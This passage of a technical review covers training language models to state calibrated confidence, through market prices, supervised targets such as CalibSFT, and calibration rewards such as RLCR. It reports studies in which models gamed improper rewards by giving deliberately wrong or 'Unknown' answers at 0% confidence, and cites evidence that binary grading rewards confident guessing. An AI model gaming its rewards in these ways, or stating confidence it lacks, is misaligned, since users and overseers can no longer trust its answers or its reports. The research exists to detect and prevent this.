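When Levy tried training models on the outcomes of real questions, they ended up answering 50% every time. Comparing this result with training on market prices would be unfair, because the questions came from other forecasting sites and the models had to look up information on Wikipedia. Levy later noted that the training method scaled rewards in a way that other researchers have since linked to overconfidence, and that this weakens the results for outcomes. Jajal and colleagues improved a model by training on outcomes alone, and Lee and colleagues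 cite two studies in which reinforcement learning on outcomes improved forecasts.

### What imitation of a market can gain

A model trained only on market prices learns their average over similar questions, so it may predict better than a thinly traded market whose price jumps around. But it also learns any error that all the prices share.

Suppose a market gives 60% to a type of event that happens 80% of the time. Training on these prices, like training on an overconfident curator's targets, would move a model that correctly predicted 80% down to 60%. A test like Levy's would also rank a model that predicts 80% below one that copies the market, so neither the training nor the test could show that a model had become more accurate than the market.

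Training on outcomes lets a model depart from the market price when it has better information. Forecasts from the takeover model trained on the mixture had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's probabilities and beat the market on the balanced score. A conventional statistical model that took the market probability as an input had a correlation of 0.75 and scored 0.186, only a little better than the market.

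A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if its errors differ from the market's. If the market is ten points too low and the model ten points too high, their average is exactly right. If the model has copied the market's error, the average is still ten points too low. Jajal and colleagues cite AIA Forecaster, a 2025 system that did worse than market prices on its own but improved on them when its developers combined the two.

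In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) gave language models news from before each question's date and compared their forecasts with those of human crowds. According to Jajal and colleagues' summary, the models came closest to the crowd early on, when people were uncertain and at least five relevant articles were available. This suggests that a model is most likely to add something in those cases, but training it to reproduce the crowd's forecasts would remove much of its chance to improve on them.

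The lower noise of prices outweighs this drawback when similar outcomes are scarce and the price reflects more information than the model has. Under the earlier bias-variance trade-off, a price that is five points off for a 70% event is a better guide than the outcomes of up to 84 similar questions. Few subjects have that many. Even the takeover dataset, which covered large deals around the world, had only about 170 bad outcomes to train on, and these were failures of very different kinds. Matching a busy market would already be a large improvement for a small model that reads a few paragraphs of news, but copying the price is more limiting for a model that can read a hundred-page merger agreement.

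## Teaching language models to write down their confidence

A curator can also put probabilities into a language model's training text, so that the model learns to write a confidence level, such as "Confidence: 70%", after an answer. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is given questions with finished responses and learns to predict each response token by token. The responses include the stated confidence, so someone has to choose the number.

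### The curator's credence or the model's success rate

Suppose a model answers that a town's bridge is older than its church, then writes down a confidence. That number could be the curator's credence in the claim, say 70%, or the model's success rate on questions of this kind, which is 55% if it gets 55 out of 100 right. Measuring the success rate requires an answer key, and the result depends on the model, while the curator's credence is the same whichever model gave the answer.

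In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at simple arithmetic. If GPT-3 copied human confidence levels, its confidence would be too low on computer security and too high on arithmetic.

In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang and colleagues trained models on crowd workers' probability estimates. The models learned to make similar estimates, which don't describe how often the models' own answers are right. Their outputs also reflected some of the disagreement among people, even though the training data contained no separate votes.

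### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on its own success rates. To their knowledge, they were the first to show a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They generated 21 kinds of arithmetic problem and divided them into sub-tasks by number of digits and format. The training set covered addition and subtraction. For each of its sub-tasks, they sampled 100 problems and calculated the share that GPT-3 got right.

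That share became the stated confidence for every answer in the sub-task, right or wrong. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the stated confidence is 19% because GPT-3 usually failed at problems of that type. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only the confidence could improve.

The researchers then tested the model on two sets of unfamiliar problems. One consisted of multiplication and division. The other had problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 found these much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training problems. Lower scores are better in every column:

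| Source of the probability | Brier score, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained on success rates | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained on outcomes | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
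| The same probability for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The second row shows results for GPT-3 trained on hard labels, which marked each answer as true or false. On the problems with several answers, stated confidence was clearly the best method, but it was still too low because most of the answers in the training data were wrong. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than a constant. Another comparison in the paper gives it Brier scores of 0.290 on the problems with several answers, which would shrink its lead there, and 0.127 on multiplication and division, which would put it ahead of the constant.

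### Written numbers do not average out

A model trained with credences as target probabilities in the loss learns the average of its targets. But when the credences are written as text, the tokens that spell each number are hard labels.

A model might be unable to distinguish between 1,000 claims, 700 of which are true. If the training text says "100%" after each true claim and "0%" after each false one, the model learns to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. Sampling from those probabilities gives an expected Brier score of 0.42. If the model always writes the most likely number instead, it writes "100%" for every claim and scores 0.30. A classifier trained on the same outcomes would assign each claim a probability of 0.70 and score 0.21.

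Random errors in a curator's credences don't cancel out when a model always writes the most likely number. If the curator writes 60% for 400 of 1,000 similar claims and 80% for the other 600, the model writes 80%, although the average is 72%. A developer can recover the average from the token probabilities, but users who see only the text can't. Lin and colleagues computed such an average in one experiment by weighting the model's five most likely tokens by their probabilities.

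Results on a related skill suggest that models learn such a spread of possible texts. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) taught 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution. Training on individual sampled numbers worked about as well as training on the full distribution.

### How CalibSFT builds its targets

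Most language models start out stating their confidence within a narrow range. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

This narrow range limits later training with rewards based on outcomes, because such training learns only from the numbers that the model happens to write. For each possible number, the push during training is

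probability of writing it × (its expected reward − average reward)

If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, the push towards 30% is only a thousandth of the difference in reward. Wang and colleagues therefore designed CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning that first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale.

They sampled 50 responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and checked the answers automatically. They then replaced the confidence in each response with

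target = 0.5 × success rate on the question + 0.5 × correctness of the answer

where correctness is 1 or 0. If 35 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.70, so each right answer gets 0.85 and each wrong one gets 0.35. The average target is still 0.70. The success rate alone would give right and wrong answers to a question the same number. With more weight on the success rate than on correctness, a right answer to a hard question could get a lower target than a wrong answer to an easy one.

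Wang and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the report that scores best against the mixed target also scores best against the outcomes. The proof doesn't fully cover the training, which teaches the model to predict tokens. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would most often write 85% on this question, not 70%.

About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. To stop these values from dominating the training data, the researchers drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values, for a total of 34,900 training examples.

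The model trains on the confidence tokens in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right. Dropping wrong answers from the data would remove every confidence target below 0.5, because the formula always gives right answers a target above 0.5. Training on the reasoning behind wrong answers could teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

The second danger turned out to be small. When Wang and colleagues trained on the full text of wrong responses, accuracy on mathematics was 58.5%, the same as with CalibSFT. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.169, worse than CalibSFT's 0.142. Leaving out the wrong responses gave an ECE of 0.170. Training on the confidence tokens alone reduced accuracy to 43.6%.

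### What CalibSFT changed

The researchers trained the model only on mathematics questions, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly general knowledge and reading comprehension. The ranking score below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The reward in the last two rows combines correctness with a Brier penalty.

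| Training | ECE, mathematics | Ranking, mathematics | ECE, other questions | Ranking, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone more than halved the calibration error on mathematics and nearly halved it elsewhere. But outside mathematics it made the ranking worse, so the model had mostly learned to be less confident in general, and was no better at telling which of its answers were wrong. Combining CalibSFT with rewards gave the best results on all four measures. If a user wanted a guarantee that at most 10% of the accepted mathematics answers were wrong, the model could answer 63% of the questions after both kinds of training, compared with 31% after the reward alone.

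CalibSFT made calibration worse on easy problems. Before CalibSFT, the model got 94% of a set of school word problems right and had an ECE of 0.034. Afterwards, accuracy was about the same, but the ECE was 0.306 because the model had become severely underconfident. The balanced training data probably contributed, since it had equal numbers of every target value and therefore an average target of about 50%. Subsequent reward training reduced the ECE to 0.028.

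Wang and colleagues also compared several kinds of target on a smaller set of 5,400 responses. These are the results on mathematics after supervised fine-tuning alone:

| Confidence written after each training answer | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Half success rate, half correctness | 0.177 | 0.797 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.192 | 0.735 |
| Token probability of the response | 0.242 | 0.747 |
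| Another language model's rating of the response | 0.323 | 0.711 |
| Correctness alone, as 0 or 1 | 0.325 | 0.681 |
| Agreement with the model's other answers | 0.394 | 0.577 |

We would expect the poor result for correctness alone if written numbers don't average out. The comparison with the last row is less even because that method's training used only right answers and half as many steps.

The ratings by another language model are the closest thing here to a curator's credence. On the training answers, those ratings had a better Brier score than the success rates (0.247 against 0.317). The model trained on them still did much worse than the one trained on success rates, possibly because the ratings reflected flaws that the rating model could detect and the trained model could not. Many ratings were close to 0 or 1, so the trained model learned to write extreme numbers without being able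 to tell when a high or a low one was right.

### The same answer from someone else

Language models' confidence in a claim depends on who states it, though it should not. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how likely an answer was to be right, placing the same answer either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's. When the answer appeared as the model's own, confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher if the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher if it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

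The researchers made each model rate all four options of every multiple-choice question, so three-quarters of its "own" answers were wrong, and it had not chosen most of them. This is why having chosen an answer, which could be a legitimate reason for confidence in it, doesn't explain this result. The size of the effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the largest Llama model and 35 points in the larger of two Qwen models.

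Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it therefore improves calibration without any training. Where a claim appears in the training examples also matters, because a model that learns suitable credences for claims in a user's message may still be overconfident when it makes the same claims itself.

Training a model for other purposes can also disturb its confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and tracked 12 confidence scores computed from token probabilities or from the agreement between repeated outputs. Across 216 combinations of model, task and score, the score got worse in 112 and better in 104. The paper calls this a change in calibration, but it measures how well a score ranks outputs by quality.

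In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a score of 0.70. The study didn't test stated confidence, but its results suggest a risk in using success rates as training targets. If developers measure a model's success rates and then train it further on something else, its stated confidence may reflect its old success rates instead of its current ones.

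### Hedges inside training documents

Language models get most of their information from documents, not from questions with a confidence attached. A curator might try to convey credences in documents by adding "unlikely", "10% probable" or "this claim is false" to doubtful claims. It is unclear whether a model would learn these hedges as credences. Training on the sentence "It is unlikely that the bridge is older than the church" raises the probability of the words "older than the church" after "the bridge is", even though the sentence doubts that claim. The model also learns to predict the hedge. Whether it later answers "no" when asked if the bridge is older depends on how it generalises from the claim and the hedge together.

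There is little direct evidence on this question. The closest experiments vary the apparent source of a claim, not its stated probability. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model often then used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

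The researchers then rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. This made no difference to how far the model accepted the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but that rewriting also changed the documents in other ways. Acceptance fell only slightly when the researchers used a prompt after training to warn the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Because all the documents supported their claims, the experiment can't show what effect an explicit hedge would have had.

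Models can learn to discount a source if the training data shows that it is unreliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), one tag marked statements that agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and another marked statements that did not. The model then learned more from new statements with the first tag than from those with the second. The difference was small but significant. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained no evidence that some institutions are right more often than others.

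*Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on data in which two news sources described fictitious chatbots differently, along with demonstrations that matched one source more often than the other. The models gave the more reliable source's answer in every condition. This shows that they used reliability to choose an answer, but not that their confidence matched how reliable the source was. If a source is right 75% of the time, a model should give its claims a probability of about 75%, but a model that gave them 100% would choose the same answers.

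*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset whose reasoning passages contain symbols that mark individual claims as confident or uncertain. The trained models also write these symbols. In models with more than about 300 million parameters, passages in which most symbols marked uncertainty led to less factual answers, so the symbols had become a useful signal. At every size, such passages also led to answers with fewer claims.

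The result is about the models' own output, so it doesn't show whether a model assigns a lower probability to a claim flagged as uncertain in its training data than to the same claim flagged as confident. A direct test would be to attach different stated probabilities to otherwise identical invented claims, train a model on them, and then ask it about each claim without mentioning the stated probability.

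### Calibrated and honest reports

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. An honest confidence report must therefore match the probability that the model's internal state supports. That probability can differ from the curator's credence, and the model can write a number that differs from both.

Suppose a curator knows little about bridges and gives 70% to each of 200 claims about them. The model has trained on relevant parish records, so its internal state supports 95% for half of the claims and 45% for the rest. These probabilities are accurate. Before fine-tuning, the numbers it writes follow them roughly:

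| Claims | Curator's credence | Supported by internal state | Written before training | Written after training | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 70% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Other 100 | 70% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 45% |

After training on the curator's credences, the model writes 70% for every claim. Its reports become less honest, as the average gap between what it writes and what its internal state supports grows from 7.5 points to 25. But its calibration becomes perfect, with the ECE falling from 0.075 to zero, because 140 of the 200 claims are true. The Brier score does get worse, rising from 0.154 to 0.210.

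Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They think this is unlikely for GPT-3, because its confidence targets came from its own success rates and its calibration partly carried over to new kinds of problem. Success rates can still hide differences between individual answers, as when a correct answer to a rounding question gets a confidence of 19%.

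### Does training expose an existing signal?

If language models already contain a good estimate of whether they are right, fine-tuning might only need to connect that estimate to the written number. Lin and colleagues found some signs of this. With 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3's stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Arbitrary names for the five levels of confidence, such as "john" and "sam", also worked very slightly better than meaningful ones such as "lowest" and "highest", so GPT-3 wasn't relying on the words' usual meanings.

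In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal states before and after they trained its stated confidence with rewards based on outcomes. They used a logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, to see which confidence digits the model gives the most probability at each layer. The training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

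Before training, the final layers favoured high digits for right and wrong answers alike, but after training they favoured low digits for many of the wrong answers. The rest of the model's internal representations changed little, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened an existing signal.

The logit lens found little separation between right and wrong answers before training, so it doesn't establish this conclusion on its own. The small change elsewhere in the model shows only that training didn't need to rebuild much. The conclusion is more plausible given the earlier finding in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that internal activations contain a well-calibrated estimate that stated confidence doesn't reflect.

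Other results suggest that the written number also depends on things unrelated to the model's internal estimate. Lin and colleagues suspect that their model could write only percentages that had appeared in its training data. CalibSFT lowered confidence on general questions but made the ranking worse. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, and this changed the later layers considerably, so the way a model expresses doubt may affect how much it has to learn. These studies trained models on records of their own performance. Training on a curator's credences would reward a model less for using its internal estimate, because the target would be what the curator would write.

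### Hedges that match the model's own doubt

Another approach ignores the curator and tries to make a model's wording reflect how consistent its answers are. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a measure for this. For each statement in a response, it compares the confidence that the wording conveys with how often the model's other answers to the same question avoid contradicting the statement:

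faithfulness = 1 − average |confidence conveyed − share of answers that do not contradict it|

If a model names the same film director in six out of ten answers, stating that name without a hedge conveys a confidence of about 1 and scores 0.6. Adding a hedge that readers take to mean 60% raises the score to 1. The measure averages the scores over levels of consistency, so that a model can't do well by sounding certain about easy questions. A model gets about 0.5 if its hedging is unrelated to its consistency.

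Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a training method. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how consistent each answer was with the other nine. Another language model then added a matching hedge to the answer, such as "possible" for consistency between 40% and 55%, or "certain" above 90%. The hedge phrases came from research on how people translate them into probabilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on its own hedged answers.

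Before training, the three models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.53. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gained almost as much on two sets of questions that were not in the training data. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely", worked less well than including it within the answer.

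The method needs no answer key because it doesn't try to make the answers more accurate. Eikema and colleagues leave that to earlier training. If a model has learned that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and repeats this in all ten answers, the method teaches it to call the claim certain. That report would be faithful to the model's answers but badly calibrated.

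## Scoring a stated confidence against the outcome

If a model states its own credence and its answer can be checked later, the labels can stay binary and no curator has to supply one. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a program compares the answer with an answer key, and a formula turns the confidence and the result into a reward. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

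Scoring a stated confidence against the outcome also avoids a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, where a model trained on different written numbers doesn't learn to write their average. If a model can't tell 1,000 claims apart and 700 of them are true, writing "70%" for each gets a lower average Brier penalty than writing "100%", so training favours "70%" once the model happens to try it.

Reinforcement learning is unnecessary if the possible answers form a short, fixed list. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outputs a probability for every option, so a proper scoring rule can be used directly as the loss. This has the same optimum as using the rule as a reward, with less noise. Language models that write out their answers and confidence need the reward.

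### Why a reward of 1 or 0 encourages guessing

When developers train models to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states, so the model loses no reward by being overconfident. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

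Most tests of language models give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

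### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

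A model might seem able to exploit this by giving answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0%, to avoid the penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward simplifies to

p² − (p − q)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. This leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The reward therefore favours both accuracy and calibration, and it trains the model to state its own success rate rather than a curator's credence.

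### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. In each response, the model reasoned, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated its confidence.

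They tested the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward of 1 or 0, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
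| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. With the ordinary reward, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, and its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones (a score of 0.50). RLCR raised this score to 0.69, so the model had learned more than just to state its average success rate.

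On the other datasets, RLCR's average error of 0.21 was less than half that of the ordinary reward but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. Errors also varied widely between datasets. On a set of common-sense questions, every model got about 90% right. The model trained with the ordinary reward was always about 90% confident, so it looked well calibrated there.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written discussion of uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip that discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. The model trained with the ordinary reward had an ECE of 0.37, and prompting it to discuss its uncertainty reduced that only to 0.34.

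In a second experiment, the model was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). On other subjects, the ECE was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the ordinary reward. The method worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where training on HotpotQA reduced the ECE on that dataset only from 0.36 to 0.23.

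### Why log loss fails here

Log loss is a proper scoring rule too, but using it in place of the Brier penalty can make a wrong answer more rewarding than an honest attempt. The table gives the expected reward when the model states its true chance of being right:

| Chance of being right | Reward with Brier penalty | Reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
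| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward under log loss is 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 for the log loss, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model scores higher by giving one. The same is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

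Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With log loss, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

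The collapse doesn't always happen. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than RLCR on both. Model size and question difficulty may determine whether the model learns to exploit the loophole.

A Brier penalty has the same loophole without a reward for correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained on the penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero. They prevented this by applying the training only to the discussion of uncertainty and the stated confidence, not to the answer. Accuracy was then 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08.

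### Which rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are free of this loophole. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and both functions are smooth. A reward is safe if it meets two conditions:

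f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), where h(c) is never positive

f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

The first condition concerns calibration. It makes the slope of the expected reward equal to (c − p)h(c), so the expected reward never falls as the stated confidence c rises to p, and never increases beyond that point. If h is always negative, c = p is the only best report. The second condition concerns accuracy, because the best available expected reward grows with p only if a right answer earns more reward than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises with confidence, the gap between them is smallest near 0%, so it is enough to check the condition there.

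RLCR has h(c) = −2 and gives a reward of 0 for either result at 0% confidence, so it just meets the second condition. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers the reward for a right answer at 0% confidence to −1, which violates that condition. The ordinary reward of 1 or 0 has h(c) = 0 and meets both conditions, but only because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

Tan and colleagues identify two published rewards that are not proper. One, by Ma and colleagues, penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The average absolute gap is smallest when the stated confidence equals the median of the values it is compared with, which can differ from their mean. The other, by Luo and colleagues, optimises the trade-off between errors and coverage when a user accepts only the most confident answers. This trade-off depends only on how the answers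 rank by confidence.

To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. These are its accuracies by question difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
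| Correctness with log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model learned to give up on many of these questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The relative loss of accuracy was largest on hard questions. On ordinary HotpotQA, the doubled penalty and log loss each lowered accuracy by one point or less, so a developer who tested only there could miss the problem.

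Log loss is safe if its weight is small enough and confidence is kept away from 0%. A weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of 1/203 meet both conditions. Accuracy with that weight was close to accuracy with the ordinary reward.

Safe rewards all have the same ideal report, but they can still produce different errors in practice. RLCR penalises a report that is 10 points too high exactly as much as one that is 10 points too low. Other safe rewards penalise one direction more, and models trained on them generally erred in the direction with the smaller penalty.

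### Extensions of RLCR

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to prevent confident answers based on faulty reasoning. Their model states one confidence in its answer, a, and another in its reasoning, r. They then subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- for a right answer, λ₁(a − r)²
- for a wrong answer, λ₂r²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. Lee and Lee trained several models on mathematics and compared the result with their own runs of RLCR:

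| Model and reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 or 0 | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, 1 or 0 | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

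RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by more than seven points, a much larger drop than Damani and colleagues found with Qwen. RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy and had a lower calibration error.

However, RL-ARC's reward is not proper. If both weights are 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with a chance p of being right is

a = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

The best confidence to report is 40% for an answer with an even chance of being right, and 83% for one with a 90% chance. With any positive weights, the best report is too low unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. The method may help because it lowers the confidence of models that were already overconfident. On other subjects, RL-ARC ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than RLCR did for either model in the table, which suggests that its lower error there came from lower confidence in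 general.

Another extension handles questions with several plausible answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence, and averages the Brier penalty over the list. For a feverish patient who is coughing up blood, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If it gave only tuberculosis at 40%, the doctor would have to guess what accounts for the other 60%. But the first diagnosis on the model's lists was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer.

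### Tests with a stated threshold

A test can also reward good judgment about uncertainty without asking for a number. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint of the work by Kalai and colleagues, proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

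p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. The preprint's main addition is to state the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would be serious. It also recommends adding these instructions to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

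Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they used a simple method in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

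Tan and colleagues show that averaging a model's scores over all possible confidence thresholds always gives a reward that meets their two conditions. The model states a confidence c and, at each threshold t, answers only if c is above t. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR gives more weight to low thresholds than to high ones.

Giving every threshold equal weight also produces a safe reward, but models didn't always train well with it. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model got 33% of the easiest group right with this reward and 53% with the ordinary reward. The conditions describe the best possible strategy, which training may not find.

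### Answer keys and unchecked subjects

All these methods require questions with checkable answers, so they suit arithmetic and short factual questions much better than claims about the causes of a war. Even in mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that errors in automatic checking could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

The curator still influences training through the answer key. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but the checker rejects a tenth of its right answers because of their wording. The model gets the highest reward by stating 81% confidence, which matches how often the checker accepts its answers but is lower than how often they are right. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can carry over into a model's confidence.

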